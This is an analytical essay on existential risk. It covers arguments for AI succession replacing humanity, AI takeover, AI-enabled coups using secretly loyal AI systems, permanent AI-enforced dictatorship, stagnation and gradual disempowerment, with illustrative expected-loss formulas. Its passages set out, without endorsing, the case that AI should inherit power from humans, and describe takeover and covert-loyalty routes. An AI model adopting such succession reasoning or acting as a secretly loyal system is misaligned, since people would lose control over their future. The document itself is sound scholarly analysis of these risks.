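The roboticist Hans Moravec presented an influential early version of the idea in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, which treats intelligent machines as descendants who inherit our culture instead of our genes. Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* gives a more detailed moral argument. He assumes that people will be able to build artificial minds that match ours in every morally important way, including consciousness, and that these minds could avoid defects that evolution gave us, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nobody could satisfy.

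Shiller adds the moral principle that we should greatly improve the lives of future generations when this requires comparatively little sacrifice from us, even if it changes who will exist. Most people already think it is wrong to overheat the planet for profit, even if the people who suffer later would never have been born otherwise. Shiller argues that if we have reason not to make future lives worse, we have a matching reason to make them better.

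Shiller concludes that once artificial beings can live much better lives on the same resources, humanity should let itself die out and leave the resources to them. Nobody would have to die early, because each generation could be smaller than the last, and the last people would have their artificial descendants for company. He does not defend forcing this on anyone, and he leaves open whether it is a duty or only the decent thing to do.

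Shiller argues against curing our own defects instead, because building new minds would probably be easier than repairing human bodies, and humans would still need a lot of farmland and living space. For people who value diversity, he suggests keeping a few small human communities.

The weakest step in Shiller's argument is probably the one from avoiding harm to providing benefits. Someone can believe that we must not leave our descendants badly off without believing that we must replace them with whoever would be best off. Shiller accepts that readers may take his conclusion as a reason to reject one of his premises.

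### Sutton's argument that succession is inevitable

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI by trial and error, relies more on prediction. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four steps:

1. No single organisation runs the world, and people do not agree on how to run it.
2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
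4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton infers that power will pass to AI or to AI-enhanced people. He thinks we can choose to see AIs as offspring or as strangers, and he encourages us to take pride in them. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he also considers it unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves.

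The fourth step is doubtful, because power also depends on what governments and companies hand over. Even if all four steps are right, they show only that succession will happen. Patel accepted every step but objected that kinship with AI is not reassuring, because the Nazis were human and nobody would happily leave the future to a generation of them. He wanted to teach AI honesty and a refusal to do harm, as parents teach children. Sutton questioned whether everyone could agree on universal values, but said that change should be voluntary. That is hard to reconcile with his prediction, since consent means little if succession will happen whatever people choose.

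### Who holds these views now

In September 2025, the AI market researcher Dan Faggella held a private symposium in New York on the "worthy successor", an AI so superior to people that they would want it to replace them. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. They did not necessarily agree with the idea, but Faggella told one speaker that most people in the room disagreed with his scepticism.

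The case for succession combines several premises, and few people have publicly defended all of them:

- **AI can have experiences that matter.** Faggella compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that may not be its best carrier. Shiller assumes the same premise without defending it.
- **Being human has no special value in itself.** Google's co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" in 2015 for resisting the idea that digital minds should take over. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed up AI development, has written that it has no particular loyalty to biological life.
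- **Successors could achieve much more than we can.** Faggella expects AI to be capable of kinds of bliss and moral value that people cannot imagine. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, rejects replacement but finds the arguments for it compelling, partly because machines can redesign themselves completely.
- **Nobody can prevent it.** Besides Sutton, an employee of a large AI company told Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, that superintelligence was now unstoppable and that he saw no alternative to rule by a hopefully benevolent AI.

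Musk may have changed his mind. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) quotes an October 2026 post in which he called spreading superintelligence to the stars a great success for a "biological bootloader" (a bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main software). Many readers took him to mean that AI should replace us, though he did not say in the post what should happen to people afterwards.

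The employee Teslo met was describing permanent disempowerment, not extinction. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handing control to AI. Even if that estimate is right, it is weak evidence of how many would accept extinction.

Other technologists want people to become something new. Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, recounts that the investor Peter Thiel hesitated when an interviewer asked whether the human race should endure, then said yes and described a wish for radical transformation. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that this route would also end our species, because enhanced beings would have no reason to keep ordinary humans who used up resources. Under Bostrom's definition, the transformation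 itself is harmless, and it would still not count as an extinction if the enhanced beings then killed the many people who had declined to change.

### The case against

An AI could surpass people at every task without being conscious. The philosopher Susan Schneider discusses this possibility with Faggella in *Intelligence Is Everywhere, Consciousness Maybe Not*. If AI successors felt nothing, the flame in Faggella's comparison would go out, and the only hope of value would be that they create other beings who can feel.

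**Attachment.** The philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks each of us to imagine living a normal lifespan, knowing that everyone else will die thirty days after our own death. Many projects, such as looking for a cure for cancer or passing on a tradition, would then seem pointless. Scheffler infers that much of what we value depends on other people living after us. On this view, the end of humanity is bad partly because it ends relationships and projects that people already care about, and a happier population of strangers would not replace what was lost.

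Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, uses the same idea to support the opposite conclusion. If our lives gain meaning from human-like lives that continue after us, artificial offspring could supply those lives. This is plausible for projects such as mathematics or exploration, which successors could continue, but less so for a family, a religion or a search for cures to human diseases. How much succession would preserve therefore depends on how closely the successors resembled us and whether they cared about what we had begun.

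Vox's article makes a related objection, that value is always value to someone and that we are valuable to ourselves. This is a good answer to anyone who, like Sutton, appeals to the point of view of the universe. It is weaker against Shiller, because conscious successors would be valuable to themselves too.

An AI takeover that kills eight billion people wrongs each of them, whatever the AIs achieve afterwards. Expected-value calculations give this little weight. Eight billion is less than a millionth of the ten thousand trillion future lives in Bostrom's calculation, so even a tiny improvement in the long-run future would outweigh the deaths. Someone who thinks people have a right not to be sacrificed for such gains would reject succession by force even if the successors' lives were wonderful. Shiller's argument doesn't support succession by force either.

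**Consent.** *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denied wanting people to surrender their free will to AI and said society should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. Williams reports that the public strongly opposes handing over control, and replacement would presumably be even less popular. A vote would not settle the matter, because a majority that accepted extinction would be deciding for people who did not. If everyone could refuse, some people would keep having children, and humanity would probably survive. A fully voluntary succession is therefore more likely to lead to humans and AI living side by side than to extinction.

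Each side also has a theory of why the other is biased. Shiller blames resistance on attachment to our own species. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that successionist ideas spread because they make replacement seem heroic or inevitable, which relieves the distress of thinking about AI risk. Both explanations may be correct, but neither shows whether succession would be good.

### How good would the successors have to be?

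Let *p* be the probability that the successors have lives of value or create beings who do. Let *v* be how much value their future would then contain, as a share of what humans would have been expected to achieve. If a future without such lives is worth nothing, then:

Expected loss = 1 − *pv*

Succession counts as an existential catastrophe under Greaves's 50% threshold if *pv* is below 0.5, and under her 90% threshold if *pv* is below 0.1. The numbers in the table are invented.

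| *p* | *v* | Expected loss | Catastrophe at 50%? | Catastrophe at 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 95% | Yes | Yes |
| 40% | 1 | 60% | Yes | No |
| 90% | 0.05 | 95.5% | Yes | Yes |
| 90% | 0.8 | 28% | No | No |
| 20% | 4 | 20% | No | No |

If the successors' future would be as valuable as ours (*v* = 1), *p* has to be at least 50% to avoid the lower threshold and at least 10% to avoid the higher one. In the third row, however, even near-certainty about consciousness is not enough. A single contented machine on an otherwise empty planet might have a good life while almost everything humanity could have achieved is lost.

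In the last row, *v* is greater than 1. *Superhuman Moral Standing* explains how this could happen under several theories of what makes a life matter. If pleasure matters, a machine might feel vastly more of it than we do, and if rationality matters, a machine might reason far better.

The formula is hard to trust when *v* is large. If *p* is 5% and *v* is 40, *pv* is 2, so succession would double the expected value of the future. That would make it an "existential eucatastrophe", a name Greaves discusses for events that are as good as existential catastrophes are bad. Yet there would be a 95% chance that nothing of value remained. Anyone unwilling to take that gamble needs a rule that gives more weight to bad outcomes than expected value does, and Greaves allows readers to substitute such a rule.

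The formula also leaves out the wrongs of killing people and overriding their choices. It can include Scheffler's concern, which is a reason to set *v* lower. If the successors suffered, *v* would be negative and the loss would exceed 100%.

### Is extinction by AI as bad as extinction by plague?

For the people who die, it may make no difference what kills them. Someone who cares only about them should treat extinction by AI and extinction from another cause as equally bad if both involve the same suffering.

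A plague that kills everyone destroys about 100% of the long-term value at stake, while an AI that kills everyone destroys 1 − *pv* of it, which could be much less.

This difference has to be large to change the ranking. The superforecasters' medians for extinction by 2100 were 0.38% from AI and 0.012% from pathogens. If *pv* were 0.5, the AI figure would count as 0.19%, still about sixteen times the figure for pathogens. Pathogens would rank above AI only if *pv* were above about 0.97, and nuclear weapons would do so only if it were above about 0.8. Ord's 10% for AI needs no discount because it is already an estimate of existential catastrophe.

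Such high values of *pv* are hard to defend for a violent takeover. Faggella and Shiller imagine successors that people choose or design for their good qualities. An AI that had killed everyone to achieve its goals would have shown little concern for other beings, so it would be less likely to create new ones with good lives. Its own life might still be valuable, but nobody would have selected it for the value of its life.

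Research on AI consciousness could matter a great deal to anyone who ranks risks by lost potential. Suppose there is a 50% chance (*p*) that AI successors' lives would have value, and that if they did, their future would be worth 1.5 times (*v*) a human one. Without further evidence, handing over the future would lose a quarter of the expected value, so people should refuse. With a perfect test, they could hand over only to successors whose lives had value, which would raise the expected value to 50% × 1.5 + 50% × 1, or 1.25 times that of a human future. Opponents of succession could also use such a test to expose a persuasive machine that feels nothing. If only human extinction counts as a catastrophe, the test result would not matter, because humans would be gone whether or not their successors were conscious.

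Research on AI systems' values can raise *p* even if the systems are not conscious. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the successors have good lives and, if they don't, a 10% chance that they create beings who do. Then *p* is 37%. If making AI care about the welfare of others raised that 10% to 50%, *p* would rise to 65%.

The case for consciousness research depends on whether we can find out if an artificial mind is conscious. Shiller considers it very reasonable to think that we could never know. An AI's own reports are weak evidence, because it learned to talk about feelings from text that humans wrote.

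## How do permanent dictatorship and stagnation rank when lost potential counts?

A government could rule the whole world forever without killing a tenth of humanity, and technological progress could stop without killing anyone. Permanent dictatorship and stagnation therefore get no weight under a definition that counts only extinction, and almost none under one based on collapse.

Even the deadliest governments of the twentieth century fell short of the higher death thresholds. In a chapter of Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan puts civilian deaths under totalitarian governments at over 100 million. The largest single disaster, the man-made famine of Mao's Great Leap Forward, killed 30 million people, or about 5% of China's population. A world government that starved the same share of its subjects would kill about 400 million people, which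 is still below a 10% threshold.

If catastrophe is defined by lost potential, permanent dictatorship and stagnation can both be as bad as extinction. Their rank depends on how likely they are to begin, how likely they are to last forever, and how much of the future's value they would destroy.

### Why the worst regimes ended

Caplan asks whether totalitarian regimes were bound to be short-lived or the world was lucky. He uses the term for governments that try to remake human behaviour through an official ideology, a single party, police terror and control of the media and the economy. Ordinary authoritarian governments demand less of their subjects and have lasted much longer.

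Foreign armies ended Nazi rule after less than thirteen years, when Hitler faced no serious opposition at home. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their successors relaxed the system. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping largely returned farming to private hands. Gorbachev took office in 1985 and began moderate reforms that grew beyond anyone's control, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991.

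Popular anger mattered less than one might expect. Communist rule was most secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform came when conditions were comparatively good. Caplan thinks the new leaders had lost faith in the system, partly because they could see that people in other countries were richer and happier. A regime can prevent such comparisons by isolating itself, as North Korea has done, but it then falls behind its rivals and may become easy to conquer.

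A totalitarian world government would escape this dilemma because it would have no rivals. It could even let science and the economy stagnate. Caplan thinks stagnation would make it more secure, since officials can follow a rule against all change more easily than a rule against dangerous changes.

In a 2008 Econlib post, Caplan quotes his estimate from the chapter that there is a 5% chance a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand years. The evidence behind this estimate is thin. He treats the fall of the whole Soviet bloc as basically one observation, because each country's collapse helped cause the next.

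Spread evenly over a thousand years, Caplan's 5% is about 0.5% per century, five times Ord's estimate for nuclear war. But Caplan's estimate covers very long dictatorships, which may still end, and a thousand years is only a millionth of the billion years the Earth should stay habitable. If one in ten of these regimes never ended, the existential risk would be about 0.05% per century, half of Ord's figure for nuclear war. If half never ended, it would be about 0.25%.

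In the same Econlib post, Caplan judges the book's dangers by how much they threaten people alive today, and says that only nuclear war gives him pause.

### How AI could keep a regime in power

Caplan wrote before anyone could build capable AI, though he already worried about technology. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* lists surveillance, behavioural engineering and longer-lived leaders among the developments he thought could stabilise a regime. He quotes his suggestion that a regime could use genetic tests to keep unreliable people out in a later Econlib post. Advanced AI could counter each of the main ways past regimes fell or weakened.

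| What weakened past regimes | How advanced AI could prevent it |
|---|---|
| The leader died and successors changed course, as in the Soviet Union and China | AI systems could preserve the leader's aims and go on carrying them out |
| Foreign rivals defeated the regime or showed its elite a better life | A large lead in AI could let one government dominate all the others |
| Citizens revolted, or soldiers and officials refused to obey | Automated surveillance could find opponents early, and loyal AI systems could replace soldiers and officials |

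Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman examined how long such an arrangement could last in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022). Human institutions drift because the people who run them die and each generation interprets the founding rules differently. A computer can keep digital information unchanged by comparing many copies and correcting any that differ. A regime could store an AI system that understood its founders' aims in detail and consult it whenever a new question came up. If a later system departed from those aims, the regime could replace it with the original.

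Finnveden and his co-authors conclude that an institution built this way could pursue almost any set of aims for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, if it were strong enough to defend itself. They argue that this is feasible, but their argument doesn't cover how likely anyone is to do it. They also assume that developers learn to build AI systems that reliably pursue the aims they are given.

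A dictator would first have to gain power. People who attempt a coup today need many others to cooperate, and coups often fail because soldiers refuse. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways in which AI could remove this obstacle:

- A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the head of government.
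- Someone inside an AI company could train systems to be secretly loyal to them, and other people could then install those systems in the army or the civil service.
- A small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan, hack and design weapons.

A coup in one country would lead to a permanent world dictatorship only if the new regime gained control of the world and never lost it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 5% chance of a successful AI-enabled coup in a leading country this century, a 20% chance that the new regime then gains control of the world, and a 30% chance that it then never falls. The chance of a permanent world dictatorship arising this way would be 0.3%, which is three times Ord's estimate for nuclear war but less than a tenth of his estimate for engineered pandemics. Doubling all three numbers gives 2.4%, not far below his estimate for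 pandemics.

The 80,000 Hours overview *Stable totalitarianism* reaches a similar position without the arithmetic. The only reason it gives why the problem might not be among the most important is that stable totalitarianism seems less likely than some other catastrophes.

The risks of dictatorship and AI takeover also overlap. In the discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one reader pointed out that anyone attempting such a coup must trust AI systems with enormous power and cannot easily use other people to control them. If the systems had aims of their own, the attempt could end in an AI takeover. Better methods for making AI obedient would reduce that danger, but they would also make AI more reliable for a would-be dictator. Progress on obedience could therefore raise dictatorship's rank relative to AI takeover.

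### A dictatorship with a 1% chance of escape

Greaves uses a world dictatorship to test definitions of existential catastrophe. In her example, the regime's structure and technology make it very likely to last until humanity dies out, but people have about a 1% chance of overthrowing it.

A successful revolt could still lead to the best possible future, so a definition based on that future would not count the takeover as an existential catastrophe. A definition based on the best course people could follow would not count it either, because the regime would fall if every soldier and official stopped obeying on the same day.

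Expected value gives a different answer. Let *e* be the chance of escape and *d* the value of the future under the regime, as a share of the value of a free future. If the world was almost certain to stay free before the takeover, and an escape would restore everything, then:

Expected loss = (1 − *e*) × (1 − *d*)

If the chance of escape is 1% and 5% of the value survives under the regime, the loss is about 94%. The takeover is then an existential catastrophe under both of Greaves's thresholds, even though the best possible future is as good as before. The table shows other combinations, again with invented numbers.

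| Chance of escape | Value under the regime | Expected loss | Catastrophe at 50%? | Catastrophe at 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 94% | Yes | Yes |
| 20% | 5% | 76% | Yes | No |
| 1% | 60% | 40% | No | No |
| 50% | −50% | 75% | Yes | No |

In the last row, life under the regime is so miserable that extinction would be better, so the regime meets the lower threshold even with a 50% chance of escape.

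Suppose people do overthrow the regime, though the chance was only 1%. Greaves suggests calling the takeover an existential catastrophe and the liberation an existential eucatastrophe. This seems right, because people at the time of the takeover had reason to do almost anything to prevent it, whatever happened later.

The third row of the table is a nearly permanent dictatorship that is only a trajectory change, because most of the future's value survives. MacAskill and Assadi (2026) point out in *Beyond Existential Risk* that a world under a stable dictator could be anything from the worst possible to the best possible, depending on what the dictator wanted. They consider an argument that it would probably be good, because selfish wants are fairly easy to satisfy and a dictator with a whole civilisation's resources would have almost everything left over. Even a weak wish to do good might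 decide how most of it was used.

MacAskill and Assadi are not convinced. They argue that some selfish wants have no limit, such as the wish to live as long as possible. They add that a dictator who did try to do good might be wrong about what is good and fill the universe with temples to a favourite god. These replies show that a high *d* is far from guaranteed, but not that it is unlikely. An estimate of the existential risk from dictatorship should therefore count only the regimes under which most of the value is lost. The 0.3% in the earlier example is an upper figure because it assumes that most of the value is lost under every dictatorship.

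### A pause of centuries and a permanent halt

Bostrom's category of permanent stagnation covers three situations: civilisation collapses and never recovers, it collapses and recovers repeatedly, or progress levels off far below technological maturity. The first two mostly begin with a disaster such as nuclear war, so a ranking that already includes unrecoverable collapse under nuclear war should not include it again under stagnation, where only the plateau is a new risk.

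In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill explains how progress could plateau without any disaster. New ideas become harder to find as people use up the easier ones, so steady progress needs more and more researchers. For two centuries a growing population supplied them. Birth rates have fallen below replacement level in most large countries, and a shrinking population would eventually have fewer researchers for harder problems.

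MacAskill also gives a reason to expect such a plateau to end. As long as the world contains many different societies, only one has to start growing again. A slowdown that lasts for centuries is therefore much more plausible than a permanent one, unless something makes every society the same or prevents all of them from trying.

If humanity could have a billion years ahead of it, a thousand-year pause does very little harm in itself, because it delays everything by a millionth of that time. Bostrom used similar reasoning in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) to conclude that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

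The larger harm is that people stay exposed to other dangers for longer. MacAskill compares humanity to a climber on a sheer cliff without ropes, who cannot stay still for ever and will be safe only at the top. In Ord's table, the risks from engineered pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage add up to about 3.6% per century. If those risks stayed the same during a thousand-year pause, the chance of an existential catastrophe from one of them would be about 31%, nearly twice Ord's estimate for all risks this century. If people eliminated the risk of engineered pandemics before progress stopped, the chance would be only 3%.

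The harm from a pause therefore depends on when it happens. A civilisation that stopped in 1900 would not have faced nuclear weapons or engineered pathogens. One that stopped after building dangerous technologies but before learning to defend itself against them could lose much of its expected future during the pause.

### Growth and the chance of survival

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) turned this argument into an economic model in *Existential Risk and Growth*. They define "existential catastrophe" more narrowly than Bostrom does, as extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. Stagnation at a comfortable level is not a catastrophe in their model, but it can make one more likely.

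In the simplest version, each level of technology has its own yearly chance of catastrophe, which they call the hazard rate. Adding up the hazard rate over all future time gives the cumulative risk *X*, and the chance that humanity never suffers such a catastrophe is:

P(survival) = e^(−*X*)

If technology eventually makes the world safe quickly enough, the cumulative hazard *X* is finite and humanity has some chance of surviving. If technology stops advancing while the hazard rate is above zero, *X* grows without limit and catastrophe is eventually certain. The researchers illustrate this with a world that keeps returning to its condition in 1924 and reliving the next century. Humanity might survive each repetition, but eventually one of the nuclear standoffs would end in catastrophe.

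Faster growth helps in this model because humanity spends fewer years at each dangerous level, but the effect can be modest. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, the hazard rate is 0.1% a year, technology grows by 2% a year and the chance of survival is about 65%. Skipping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

They then add a government that can give up some consumption to buy safety. When people are poor, they have good reasons to adopt risky technologies that make them richer. As they become richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they spend more on safety. The yearly risk can therefore rise at first and fall later, even if every new technology would be dangerous without regulation. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the resulting trade-off in an earlier version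 of the model, where faster growth makes each year more dangerous but shortens the time until society is rich enough to put safety first.

The model is convincing about dangers that last as long as a technology exists, such as those from a nuclear arsenal, but less so about dangers that come from creating something new. Releasing a mirror organism for the first time, or building the first AI far more capable than people, might carry a single large risk at that moment. For such risks, Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a complete halt before the dangerous step is safest. If each step carries a fixed risk, taking the steps faster or slower does not change the total risk.

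They also assume in the second part of the model that governments respond sensibly to danger. They acknowledge that severe, lasting policy failures could reverse the result, and that the model is not an argument against regulating risky technologies.

The model shows that a catastrophe is certain in the end if humanity stays on a risky plateau, but it may take a very long time to happen. If the yearly risk were one in a million, the average wait would be a million years. The model therefore leaves open whether a pause of a few centuries would do much harm.

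Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude in a newer version that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually above zero and may easily be high. Aschenbrenner overgeneralizes when he sums up in *The Risks of Stagnation* that stagnation is risky and growth leads to safety. That holds when the main dangers come from existing technologies, but Ord attributes most of the risk to technologies not yet built.

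### Does fast AI progress remove the risk?

AI progress in 2026 has weakened the main argument for expecting a plateau. If AI systems can do research, the supply of researchers no longer depends on the birth rate. Agents that can do a day's skilled work already exist, and companies can run many copies of them.

*Making AI Inevitable* (2025) describes stagnation as a world in which bottlenecks outnumber innovations, and suggests that the fast progress of the last few centuries may be an anomaly. AI can write code and propose theories quickly, but people still have to build laboratories, run trials and generate electricity.

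Bottlenecks like these could slow progress for decades, but it is much harder to see how one could last for a billion years. An obstacle that no society could ever overcome would have to be a limit set by nature. A civilisation that had reached the limits of what is feasible would be technologically mature, so under Bostrom's definition it would not be stagnating.

The more plausible routes to a permanent halt are political. *Our society lacks good self-preservation mechanisms* reproduces Bostrom's 2002 list of causes, which includes a misguided world government that stops technological progress. A regime that feared change could ban such progress, and AI would help it detect violators. Fast AI progress makes an accidental plateau less likely, but it could make an enforced one easier to maintain.

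*Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed* argues that a pause in AI research is itself risky because it makes stagnation more likely. This concern is reasonable for a ban with no end date and a single powerful enforcer, but weak for a pause of a few years or decades, because the countries that agreed to stop could still start again.

Permanent stagnation probably belongs well below AI takeover and engineered pandemics if it is ranked as a separate entry. Nobody has a good estimate of its probability, but it would mostly result from a collapse or a dictatorship, which the ranking already includes. Like climate change, a long pause in progress matters more as a risk factor than as a separate entry.

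### Can anyone forecast permanence?

Nobody can observe that a dictatorship is permanent. The Soviet Union lasted about seventy years, which is almost no evidence about whether a dictatorship could last a billion years. A sceptic can fairly object that dictatorship's high rank depends on a forecast that no one could check.

The forecast also requires a very stable regime. Suppose a regime has the same chance of falling every year, and people would otherwise have a billion good years. For the regime to use up half of those years on average, its yearly chance of falling must be below about 1.6 in a billion. No human institution has come close to being that stable. The overview *Stable totalitarianism* notes that every past totalitarian regime eventually gave way to outside forces, internal resistance or a gradual change in values.

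One reply is to use expected value, which requires only a probability that the dictatorship is permanent. Suppose a new world dictatorship has a 95% chance of lasting a thousand years and a 5% chance of never falling because digital lock-in works. If life under it has no value, the expected loss is about 5% of the future's value, almost all of it from the chance of permanence. The takeover itself falls below both of Greaves's thresholds, but the chance of permanent lock-in still adds to existential risk, as does the chance of never recovering from a nuclear war.

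Under the hindsight definition that Greaves considers, the dictatorship with a 1% chance of escape would have a 99% chance of being a catastrophe, and its subjects could never be sure whether it was one. They could still know, before or after the takeover, that the dictatorship was worth preventing.

This reply shows how to use a probability of permanence, but not how to estimate one. We can't estimate it from past regimes, because none of them had AI. The best evidence would come from testing whether AI systems can keep the same aims through many rounds of copying and replacement. Researchers can begin those tests long before anyone could build a permanent regime.

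The length of the future matters as well. If humanity would otherwise face a constant yearly risk of extinction and expect to last *L* years, a dictatorship that lasts *D* years takes up this share of the expected time:

1 − e^(−*D*/*L*)

If *L* is a thousand years, a thousand-year dictatorship takes up 63% of the expected future, which passes the 50% threshold if life under it has no value. If *L* is a million years, the share is 0.1%. People should therefore count Caplan's thousand-year regime as an existential catastrophe if they expect humanity to die out soon anyway, but if they expect a very long future, a regime has to last far longer to count.

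The sceptic's objection also affects extinction, though less severely. Parfit's argument that extinction is far worse than the death of 99% of people depends on a forecast of how long the survivors' descendants would have lasted, so someone who rejects all forecasts over such periods loses that argument too. But assessing extinction requires only a forecast of the future people would otherwise have had, because nobody doubts that extinction is permanent. Assessing permanent dictatorship also requires estimating the chance that the regime never falls, and the risk changes in proportion to that estimate. In the example of the AI-enabled coup, cutting that chance from 30% to 3% would reduce the risk from 0.3% to 0.03%, moving dictatorship from above nuclear war on Ord's list to below it.

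## Can a gradual loss of values be a catastrophe if nobody dies?

People could lose most of the future's value without a dictator taking power or anyone intending the loss. In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2020) calls this value erosion. A company that protects its customers' privacy may earn less than a rival that sells customer data, so it has a reason to stop protecting privacy. The same pressure applies to anything people value that makes them less competitive. Dafoe's other present-day examples are relative equality and markets without monopolies. He thinks competition could eventually fill the world with countries, companies or AI systems that lock in bad values.

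Only the potential-based definition can count such a loss as a catastrophe, because everyone might survive it and industry might grow faster than ever.

### Competition between minds

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, takes this idea to an extreme. Most people today do not try to have as many descendants as possible. Incomes have therefore grown faster than the population, and people can spend some of the surplus on friendship, music and sport. Bostrom imagines that people learn to copy human minds into computers, where the minds could reproduce almost instantly:

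1. Some digital minds make as many copies of themselves as they can afford, and the population grows faster than the economy.
2. Average income falls to roughly what a mind needs to keep running.
3. Minds that spend time on anything except work earn less and make fewer copies, so their share of the population shrinks.

The remaining workers might be conscious but do only repetitive work. Or they might hand over arithmetic to specialised software, then language and finally their own decisions, until society was rich and complex but contained no conscious minds.

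Bostrom does not predict either outcome. He argues that consciousness and play evolved under past conditions, and that nobody knows whether they will still be an advantage. He adds that the result could be a disaster even if minds that enjoy life did not decline in number, because others could take nearly all the resources.

Competition has changed the world against people's wishes before. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi gives the example of farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future that competition pushes in a direction almost no one would have chosen.

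He thinks three things could prevent one: a world government, strong agreements between rivals, or defences so good that a group can safely ignore its competitors. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of them, then:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong agreements) × P(no strong defences)

The second and third probabilities assume that the earlier safeguards are missing. With invented values of 70%, 60% and 50%, the result is at least 21%. This is not the probability of a catastrophe, since a future that nobody chose could still be good. The figure also has no end date, so it can't be compared directly with Ord's estimates for the next century.

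Bostrom argues that only a world order with a single highest decision-maker could control this kind of competition, for example by taxing the minds that crowd out others. Such an order could be democratic, but Assadi warns that a world government might become a tyranny. Reducing the risk of value erosion could therefore increase the risk of permanent dictatorship.

### Institutions that no longer need people

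Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a route that does not require digital copies of human minds. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they depend on them:

- **Economies** need workers and customers. Wages make up about 60% of US GDP, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%.
- **Governments** need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which has given them a reason to educate people and extend political rights.
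- **Cultures** need people to pass them on, so ideas that ruined a community tended to disappear with it.

If AI did the work, generated the tax revenue through company profits and produced most of the culture, institutions could neglect people with few consequences for themselves. Changes in one area could also speed up changes in another. For example, companies could use the profits from replacing workers to influence laws and public opinion, which would help them replace more workers. Unlike a sudden takeover, this process does not require any AI system to seek power.

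Kulveit and colleagues use the term relative disempowerment for cases where people may grow richer while their share of influence shrinks towards nothing. This would not be a catastrophe under either the extinction-only or the collapse-based definition. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. If enough people then starved, all three definitions could apply.

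Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes another slow process with a sudden end. In her thought experiment, set in 2040, AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and rights violations have also weakened society. A fairly modest shock could then cause an unrecoverable collapse. The collapse-based definition counts this outcome despite its gradual causes, so this accumulative risk is only partly a case of value erosion.

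### When does the catastrophe happen?

Suppose society becomes 1% worse each year and then stays at whatever level it reaches. The share of its original value left after *n* years is:

0.99^*n*

The loss passes Greaves's first threshold, more than half, after 69 years and the second, more than 90%, after 230. But no single year brings a loss of more than 1%, and even someone who compared each decade with the one before would see a loss of less than 10%.

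A gradual loss of values is hard to fit into Ord's definition. Kasirzadeh quotes him as using "catastrophe" to mean a "single decisive event", not a combination of events whose total effect is bad. He could date the catastrophe from the point of no return, but there may not be one, because the chance of reversing the decline might fall slightly each year.

Greaves's test works better if the whole process counts as one event. The 69 years together then pass the 50% threshold, although no single year does. But the result depends on the starting date. Counting from year 35 gives a loss of only 29% by year 69. The result also depends on whether later generations might undo the damage, because a chance of repair lowers the expected loss, as a chance of escape does for a dictatorship.

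### A narrow target

So far, "loss" has meant a fall from the present level or from what people could expect. In *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that a society could keep improving and still miss most of the value it could have had. They call a future near-best if it has at least 90% of the value of the best one humanity could realistically achieve, and mostly great if it has at least 50%. They measure value using gambles. A future has half the value of the best one if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a 50–50 gamble between the best future and early extinction.

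They describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live happily and freely, without war or environmental destruction. Such a world could still contain an enormous moral mistake that hardly anyone noticed. If most minds were digital and people owned them like software, most of the population might be far worse off than necessary. If digital minds received full voting rights, they might soon outvote everyone else, which anyone who thinks human values matter most would consider a disaster. A society confined to one solar system might also miss nearly all the value of one that filled a galaxy.

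A simple model shows how one flaw could do so much damage. Suppose the value of the future is the product of five independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, and each is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but the future's average value is only 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. A future better than three quarters of the others is worth 0.034, and one in the top 0.1% is worth at least 0.48.

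The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the factors multiply. A society that scores 0.8 on all five is worth 0.33 if its value is the product of the scores, but 0.8 if it is their average. Someone who thinks a lot of freedom can make up for a little less diversity should therefore expect a wider range of societies to be highly valuable.

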